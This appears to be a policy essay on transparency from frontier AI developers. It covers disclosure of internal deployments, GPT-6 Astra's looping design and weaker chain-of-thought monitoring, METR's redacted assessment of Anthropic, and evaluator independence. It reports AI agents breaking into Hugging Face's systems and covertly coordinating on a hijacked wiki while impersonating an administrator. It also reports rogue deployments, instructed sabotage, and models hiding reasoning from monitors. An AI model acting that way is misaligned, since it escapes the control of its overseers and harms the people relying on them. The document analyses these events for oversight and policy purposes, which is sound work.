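According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might, for example, start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. The danger depends on the company's controls as well as on the model, so testers who see only the model miss part of it. In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company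 that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of the finished product could not have caught this incident because it arose much earlier in development.

Outsiders may also hear of such incidents late. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to cooperate on tasks, and one made an account that imitated an administrator's name by using a Cyrillic letter. According to Moody (2026), a writer for Techdirt, OpenAI seems to have known about the episode for months before it became public in September 2026.

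### Fifteen questions about internal models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) turned the general demand for openness into a list of disclosures. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it for sensitive work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's own systems. They include models that customers can also buy, reasoning that the company's controls over such work matter either way.

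| Question for the developer | What the answer would tell outsiders |
|---|---|
| How are the internal models related to public ones? | What safety training they probably had |
| How do they score on a few tests of AI research and programming? | Whether they have suddenly improved at work that speeds up AI development |
| What share of the company's internal model use do they account for? | How fast it is automating its research |
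| How do their abilities differ from those of public models? | Whether it has made a large hidden advance, for example in hacking |
| What tasks do they do? | Whether they work on anything risky, such as training data |
| How long do they run without human direction? | How serious an accident could become |
| What share of changes to the training system does a human expert review, and how? | Whether errors or sabotage could slip into the next model |
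| What safeguards are in place? | Whether the company takes adequate precautions |
| How has the company tried to defeat them? | Whether they hold up under attack |
| How do the models score on tests of misbehaviour and of how well monitors can follow them? | Whether the safeguards match the risk |
| Which uses does the company prohibit? | Whether it has considered dangers such as a model changing its own weights |
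| What rules and reporting channels do staff have? | Whether employees can raise concerns |
| What worrying behaviour does it watch for, and how would it respond? | Whether it has a plan |
| How does it review these practices? | Whether they keep up with changing models |
| Who has access? | How large the insider risk is, and how few people control the models |

Charnock and colleagues admit that disclosing many of the answers would have drawbacks. The share of use could reveal a company's research strategy, and rivals that saw it rise might speed up their own automation. An account of how a model relates to others could reveal a new training run well before release. Descriptions of tasks could show competitors a new way to use AI. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Several answers could simply embarrass the company.

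Charnock and colleagues nearly always recommend that companies publish a summary and give the details to evaluators or regulators in confidence. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's use of its models changes significantly. For companies that won't answer everything, they suggest starting with four subjects: differences from public models, safeguards, the behaviour the company watches for, and human review of the training system.

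The question about human review is the most useful of the four because the answer includes a number that outsiders can follow over time. A company could answer the others with a few reassuring sentences. Charnock and colleagues also want to know how many defects the reviewers find, but they suggest that this may belong in private reports, since it could expose gaps in oversight. That is a poor reason to withhold a total from the public, because gaps in oversight are what outsiders most need to hear about, and a total would hardly tell an attacker where they are.

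Charnock and colleagues also think that developers have little incentive to mislead, because their reports leave a written record. This seems optimistic, since a false statement harms a company only if somebody finds out. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can hardly check a report about models they can't examine. They do not estimate how much staff time the reports would take.

### Conclusions or evidence?

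Many of these questions concern loss of control, the danger that AI systems will act against people's wishes and people will be unable to stop them. METR, which also assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026, has published a proposal to keep the public better informed about this danger. Its president told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

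Ajeya Cotra, who ran the exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. It explains why a company's conclusions, or even an auditor's, are not enough. An inspector can certify a lift because engineers agree on what makes one safe, but nobody has a settled method for finding out whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to pass. An auditor would therefore have no agreed standard to apply, and researchers need to see the evidence to develop one.

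If Cotra is right about the state of the science, a confidential report to one regulator is a weak substitute for publication, because a few officials would have to settle questions that the whole field has not settled. A certificate might be enough if the tests were mature.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, would go much further. In its *Plan A*, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI together. Everyone could see nearly everything that any one AI researcher could see, including training code and designs, and everyone could run experiments. Each country could then object to work it found dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this openness the plan's main mechanism. The openness makes sense only as part of an agreement to stop racing. If the agreement collapsed, each country would have the other's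 methods, and the race would be closer than before.

### The design of GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, a day or two before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported that part of the model used a technique called recurrent depth, or looping. This technical detail became both a possible trade secret and evidence about safety.

A Transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of processing units called blocks. Each block normally has its own weights. A looped Transformer passes the numbers through some or all of its blocks again before producing the next token. Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that passes the numbers through all 22 of its blocks twice. It therefore does 44 rounds of processing with the weights of 22 blocks.

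The second pass takes as much computation as 22 more blocks would, but the model needs less memory for its weights. Looping can also make training cheaper. Raschka describes a recent experiment that compared looped and ordinary models with the same compute per token. The looped models needed an estimated 7 to 18 percent less training compute to predict text equally well. If that held for a run costing $1 billion, it would save $70 million to $180 million, so a developer has good reason to keep a working recipe to itself.

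Looping worries safety researchers because the extra processing happens in numbers that people can't read. Developers monitor a reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can do more processing between words may need to write less. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations called readable reasoning a unique but imperfect opportunity for AI safety. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

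Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry" (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the technique "potentially reckless" and noted that reading the models' reasoning had been one of the only ways to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face. Several other experts worried less about Astra itself than that rivals would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

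Pachocki replied that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He thought monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture, and he promised more details later. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also told critics that OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That comes close to confirming the technique, though Raschka considers it officially unconfirmed.

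Outsiders can learn little from the comparison with GPT-4 because OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth. Raschka notes that the statement would also be true of a model with no loops and twice as many ordinary blocks.

### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI was much more open about its test results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists the decline among its seven main points, where readers in a hurry would see it.

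To measure this, OpenAI gave Astra tasks and asked a second model, the monitor, what Astra had done. The score combines two rates:

score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. But in two of the tests, Astra was harder to monitor even when the texts were equally long.

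OpenAI also tested whether Astra could control the style of its written reasoning when instructed, for instance by alternating capital and small letters. A model that can do this may also be able to keep incriminating material out of that reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. When told not to reason about a question at all, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

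In another test, OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out secret sabotage while doing a programming task. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions did much better than those limited to its reasoning, and one designed for the test caught nearly every case. OpenAI's actual monitoring system sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team. OpenAI told the model to misbehave in these tests, and in its other tests Astra broke rules less often than its predecessor.

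OpenAI was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Three days after the release, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gave other causes for the decline in monitoring. Models' reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers have to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down.

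Raschka finds it plausible that looping is not the cause, since more capable models make fewer mistakes and need fewer words. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, accepts that greater ability explains much of the drop but argues that the drop is too steep for ability to explain all of it. Earlier OpenAI research had found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) reduces a model's control over its reasoning, but Astra's control increased during such training. The post suggests that Astra may have trained on text about how laboratories monitor models, and it lists looping as a possible but small contributor.

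Outsiders can't tell whether looping affects how well monitors work on Astra, because they don't know how much it loops and can't compare it with a version that doesn't. The basic idea of looping has been public since at least 2018, so it can't be OpenAI's secret. The secret could be the number of passes, the choice of blocks or how to make looping work at this scale, and these are the details a rival would learn from. OpenAI could address the safety question with much less disclosure, by publishing how well monitors performed on two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without. A rival would learn that looping works, but not how to build it.

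### Research that developers hold back

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported on Google DeepMind's stricter vetting of papers. Former researchers told the newspaper that the laboratory was especially reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad beside others. One person said it had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers about security flaws and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the flaws.

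DeepMind's reasons for withholding papers are hard to establish from anonymous accounts. If it had only wanted to protect its products, it would have had little reason to suppress a paper about a competitor's. The newspaper was told that publication might have looked like a hostile act. Whatever the reasons, the published papers give a distorted picture of DeepMind's research, because the missing ones are not a random sample.

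A developer can also withhold the means to do research. Astra can run without written reasoning, and tests by the British government's AI institute suggested that the length of the mathematics tasks it could do in this mode, measured by the time they would take, had grown about tenfold. Some test questions may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure. OpenAI has no plans to offer the mode to customers. That may make the product safer, but it also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests.

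### Water in The Dalles

Some outsiders want operational detail for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. Companies often ask local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before revealing plans for a data centre. These agreements may cover the company's name and the site's expected use of power and water, so residents can end up debating a project without knowing how much of either it will need.

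In 2021 *The Oregonian* asked the city of The Dalles, Oregon, how much water Google's data centres used. The city refused to say, calling the figure a trade secret, and sued the newspaper after the district attorney told it to release the records. It agreed to release them in December 2022. Google's data centres were using more than a quarter of the city's water, and their consumption had nearly tripled in five years.

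The claim to secrecy had some basis, because a competitor could estimate a site's computing power from its water use. Evaporating a litre of water removes roughly 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so a site that evaporates a million litres a day removes heat at a rate of about 28 megawatts. But residents share the same water supply, and the estimate is rough because sites use different kinds of cooling. Google has since published yearly water figures for individual sites.

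### Can disclosure backfire?

Lay readers can misunderstand raw detail. After the release of Astra, a commentator on X took OpenAI's charts to show that the model almost always got away with secret tasks under monitoring. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls this an overreaction, because monitors that see the model's actions would still catch most of these tasks. OpenAI removed one chart from the system card six days after publication to reduce confusion. Pachocki feared that "confused reporting" about looping could lead rivals to copy something OpenAI had not done, setting off a race to build models that nobody can monitor.

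The risk of misunderstanding is a good reason to explain results carefully, but a weak reason for secrecy. The confusion about looping began with a leak about a design that OpenAI had not described. Specialists who can read a system card also corrected some of the misunderstandings within days, which they could not have done without the data.

Disclosure can also become a formality. A company can truthfully say that it monitors its internal models whether its monitors catch nearly everything or very little. Charnock and colleagues worry that developers will treat their list as the most they need to do, and that a company will defend weak practices by pointing to a competitor with worse ones. Their preference for public summaries makes the problem worse, because a company can easily write a summary that reveals nothing. Numbers leave less room for vagueness. Readers learned more from OpenAI's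 60.9 percent figure than they would have from any general statement about its commitment to monitoring.

A more serious danger is that companies will stop looking for problems, or stop writing them down. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer may examine its own practices less closely if it has to publish what it finds. The effect depends on what the rule requires. A company that has to publish every internal test result can avoid embarrassment by running fewer tests. That approach is less likely to work if the company has to report what share of training changes a human expert reviewed, because admitting that it didn't measure this would also be embarrassing.

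No such rule can make employees write frankly about a problem in an internal message that they expect outsiders to read. Aviation regulators faced the same difficulty, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, which removes their names and publishes what others can learn from the reports. A similar programme could protect an engineer who reports a failed safeguard while still letting the public know that it failed.

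## What may outside evaluators publish?

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI said days later they should have "editorial independence". In November, METR published its conclusions about how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

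The promises were about embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They need the developer's permission to enter, so the two sides must agree on what the evaluators may publish afterwards. Outside experts responded to the offer with a letter setting conditions, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supported, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

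### What the companies wanted to control

On 13 October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said the companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One of them described two safeguards under discussion. Employees of the developer might watch the evaluators work, and evaluators embedded at one developer might have to stay away from other developers while they were there.

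The fear is reasonable, because some researchers already move between developers and evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) mentions an Anthropic employee who had recently left for METR. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

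Such risks justify strict rules about who sees a secret and how evaluators store it. They are a weaker reason to control what evaluators publish, because someone who wanted to pass a method to a rival would be unlikely to do it in a public report. An evaluator could still reveal a secret by mistake, so a developer has good reason to read a draft, but it doesn't need the power to stop publication.

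Both safeguards also have drawbacks. Staff may speak less frankly to an evaluator while a colleague watches. If a ban on working at two developers at once had applied to whole organisations, METR could not have written its *Frontier Risk Report*, which compared information from four companies over the same month. A ban that applied only to individuals would do less damage, because an organisation could send a separate team to each company.

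*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not describe all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they got to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large.

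Stan also describes a contract that Reuters saw, which supposedly lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, or with the terms METR has published, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. It would be unwise to conclude from Stan's sentence that evaluators have this right.

On 20 October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers had agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced its new policy on evaluators, and they expected different terms in future. Anthropic did not use either power, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

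A veto over publication is much stronger than a right to redact, because a company can use a veto to hide that an evaluator found anything at all. Redaction is less harmful if the evaluator can tell readers about it, because they then know that evidence was withheld and can ask for it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public.

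METR had about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

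The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development (R&D). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one.

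Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how quickly the score had risen in two periods:

speed-up = points gained per month since October 2025 ÷ points gained per month before

If the score had been rising by one point a month and then began rising by 1.9 points a month, the speed-up would be a factor of 1.9. A year at the new rate would bring almost as much progress as two years at the old one.

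METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, most of which fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate was only 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic trained its models less closely to the tests than other developers did.

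Scores from newer, unreleased models also helped raise the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress was otherwise no faster than before. Anthropic let METR publish the unreleased models' scores, which gave outsiders some evidence they could not have collected themselves.

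METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the extra speed, though it was unsure of this figure too. It confidently ruled out a faster increase in training compute as the explanation. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### What Anthropic removed

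METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, so Anthropic kept the promise about key findings in a narrow sense. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that had most informed those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material.

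METR used this right by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and by describing other important redactions where they occurred in the text. However, it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa.

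Anthropic's argument is stronger here than it would be for most safety tests. To explain why a laboratory is improving its models faster, an evaluator has to discuss what the laboratory changed, and a rival could make the same changes. Publication could therefore speed up the whole industry, which might worsen the danger that METR was studying. A person who knew about past dealings with the companies told Reuters that disputes and redactions arise because valuable secrets and evidence about risk can overlap.

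But the public also lost evidence about what happens next. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a step that AI does not make faster, such as waiting for a training run to finish. Computer scientists use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate its effect:

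overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of time AI can't shorten + share it can shorten ÷ speed-up of that work)

In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as very loose evidence. If they were right, a project that had originally spent half its time waiting would go only about 1.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI could at most double its speed. If waiting had taken up a tenth of the time, the project would go 5.7 times faster, with a maximum of 10.

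The shares in this example are invented, but they show how bottlenecks could give two companies very different prospects even if both are working about twice as fast today. Readers know that METR didn't find a bottleneck likely to stop further acceleration, but they can't examine the analysis or judge how confident to be in that finding. Anthropic could perhaps have let METR publish a rough range for the share of research time that AI can't shorten. A rival would learn little from that range about how to train a model.

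### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also revealed a difference between two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) accordingly reported on 14 August that Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast.

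Brinsa recounts that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

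The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But an estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5 percent below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Readers who saw only the public version could reasonably think that Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, when it had told METR that it hadn't.

Commercial secrecy hardly justifies omitting Anthropic's admission that the speed-up might be more than twofold. The admission reveals no training method, and rivals already knew from the public report that Anthropic's research was significantly faster but probably less than twice as fast. They would have gained almost nothing from learning how unsure Anthropic was.

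The August statement and METR's November estimate measure different things, however. Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would go without AI, while METR was comparing the progress of its models with an earlier period. If progress had doubled and AI had caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level:

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

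METR's "about twice as fast" therefore doesn't prove that the August statement was wrong. The private report is better evidence that the statement was incomplete, because it shows what Anthropic itself thought at the time.

The wording also mattered for safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement almost 12 weeks after newspapers and websites reported Anthropic's account.

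### How the terms have changed

METR's November 2026 assessment was redacted much more heavily than its earlier work. The table compares six METR publications. In the first three, METR reviewed reports that Anthropic wrote and edited itself. In the *Frontier Risk Report* and the November assessment, the companies could remove information from METR's own text.

| Publication | Subject | The company's power | What readers did not get |
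|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Anthropic redacted its own report and asked METR to comment | Small technical details |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic redacted its own report and showed METR the full text | Five passages |
| May 2026 | Automated research at Anthropic | Anthropic chose which evidence to put in its own report | Internal tests, monitoring data and full survey results |
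| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | AI agents inside four companies | Companies could redact information or withdraw, but not block the report | Little that METR considered important |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact or veto METR's review | Nothing that Anthropic removed from the review |
| 5 November 2026 | The pace of progress at Anthropic | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

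METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) judged Anthropic's redactions by their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement. Anthropic had cut details of its data filtering and training methods, the differences between generations of its models, and the state of its internal research. The review found the redactions justified on balance, because the details would plausibly help competitors and would add little to safety.

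METR asked for one change. Anthropic had removed its reasons for thinking that Claude Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR considered these reasons important and recommended that Anthropic summarise them. Anthropic then disclosed that it had shown METR an estimate of how much more effective compute it had used for the newer model, but it did not publish the estimate. Effective compute counts better methods as if they were extra computing power, so publishing the estimate would have given rivals an idea of Anthropic's progress in both methods and computing power.

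Anthropic also revised the report in response to METR's criticisms. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. Private review gave the public a better report, though readers of the final version can't see most of the mistakes METR caught.

Similarly, for the March review, METR read the complete report on Claude Opus 4.6, including the five text passages missing from the public version, and said in its published summary that the evidence was generally clear.

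METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research. METR (2026) found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and, in METR's view, poorly designed questions. It had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, a mistake readers could hardly have discovered from a summary of the results. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests.

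Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that section, but it had not necessarily published all the evidence. The section relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published them. Because a company can leave information out of a report instead of redacting it, the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open the report is.

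### The four-company report

For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop. METR stated that it had seen no additional redacted information important to this conclusion, except where it noted otherwise.

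The report did not need the companies' approval. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. METR considered this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, some of which had required it to submit reports for approval.

Even so, any company could have left the exercise without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the use of its information. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details. METR mentioned these changes only if it judged them highly relevant, and it admitted that this judgment was subjective. METR lost several interesting details that supported its main points.

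METR also acknowledged that it objected only to fairly serious redactions because it needed good relations with the companies. It said it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and that it avoided drawing attention to differences between the companies. Readers can therefore put some trust in the overall conclusion but should not infer that the four companies were equally safe.

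OpenAI has also redacted METR's work. METR's 2025 public report on GPT-5 left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, details of a checklist that OpenAI had answered, and context about an earlier private report. Sato, who commented on the evaluation for METR, said the cuts did not affect its conclusions. This is more reassuring than METR's statement about Anthropic in November 2026, but the evaluations addressed different questions, and METR did not need a full account of OpenAI's research progress to judge whether GPT-5 was dangerous.

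The comparison does not show that Anthropic is simply more secretive than OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, METR has found and published new weaknesses in both companies' systems for monitoring their AI agents, each time after about three weeks of testing. METR has not published an equally detailed study of how fast OpenAI is improving its models, and such a study would probably raise the same dispute over training secrets.

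### How much can a hidden finding prove?

A finding can be informative even if readers never see the evidence. How far they should change their minds depends on how much more often the evaluator would report that finding if it were true than if it were false:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of this finding if true ÷ chance of this finding if false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a company's progress has doubled. A careful evaluator might report a doubling in 80 percent of cases where there was one and in 20 percent of cases where there wasn't. Its report of a doubling would raise the reader's probability to 80 percent. If another evaluator also reported 80 percent of real doublings, but falsely reported one in 60 percent of the other cases, its report would raise the probability only to 57 percent.

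Readers have to guess these error rates from the evaluator's past work, its access to the company and its willingness to admit doubt. METR does fairly well on all three. It disclosed the disagreement within its team and published estimates much lower than its main one, and it had criticised Anthropic's evidence in May.

Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, because if they publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and a company can safely hire evaluators who ask easy questions. Cotra says METR's report on its investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident came close to publishing that much. METR did not publish its prompts or code, but Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as the people who wrote them.

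Readers of the November assessment are in a worse position because they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. METR had to weigh conflicting evidence instead of reading the answer off a chart, and it conceded that readers must trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

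Mowshowitz thinks the unpublished evidence makes METR's case stronger than the public version suggests. That may be true, since METR drew its conclusions from all the evidence. But raising the estimate above two for that reason would count the unpublished evidence twice, because METR had already taken it into account when it settled on "about twice as fast" and on a plausible range as low as 1.3.

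Anthropic's interests give readers little help in deciding whether to believe METR's finding. People usually find an evaluator more credible when it criticises its host, because the host would have preferred silence. METR's finding did cast doubt on Anthropic's public statement from August, but rapid progress may appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The finding also supported Amodei's argument that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the industry should slow down.

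A company's power to veto a report causes a different problem, because it affects which findings readers see. Suppose evaluators examine ten companies and find serious problems at four, three of which block publication. The public sees seven reports, one of which describes serious problems. Even if every report is accurate, problems appear to affect 14 percent of the companies instead of 40 percent. Readers could allow for this if they knew that three reports were missing, but they won't know if companies can withdraw silently.

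### Who pays and who chooses

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR has said it accepts no funding from frontier developers. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months.

In September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying Faculty, and conceded in the same announcement that evaluation should not work this way, according to a Next Web report. In October, Anthropic listed independence among the things an evaluator needs, saying that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

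An evaluator that hopes for more work from Anthropic has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the evaluator is a large consulting company that doesn't depend on one contract. If Faculty counts as one of the new firms whose reports Anthropic must approve, Anthropic can also decide whether the public sees Faculty's findings. In that case, a favourable report from Faculty would deserve less weight than the same report from an evaluator that Anthropic doesn't pay and whose reports it can't block.

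An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that these arrangements matter. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had some auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. The auditors could also measure smoke with a standard instrument, while AI evaluators have no such instrument for most of the risks they study.

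METR's restraint in the *Frontier Risk Report* shows that payment is not the only source of pressure on evaluators, since even an unpaid one needs the company to let it in again. Personal ties can also raise doubts. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Others reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well qualified to assess one.

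One alternative is to use defence contractors such as Booz Allen, which already evaluate AI systems for clients, but they also depend on those clients. Elon Musk suggested another, that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. They would have the necessary expertise, but the reviews would expose each company's secrets to the people it most wants to keep them from, unless someone found a way to check claims without revealing the details.

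At present, a developer can also refuse an evaluator it doesn't want. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. One refusal does not prove that Anthropic feared the result, and the company gave METR unusually deep access during the same period. But as long as developers choose their own evaluators, the public can't tell whether they picked the most capable one or the one least likely to cause trouble. An independent body could remove this doubt by assigning evaluators and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. It would also need the power to stop developers from vetoing reports or dropping out without notice.

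## What must developers disclose by law?

Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their training data, and to give officials more information than the public receives. None of these laws requires developers to publish their training methods, total compute or chip contracts.

### California, New York and Illinois

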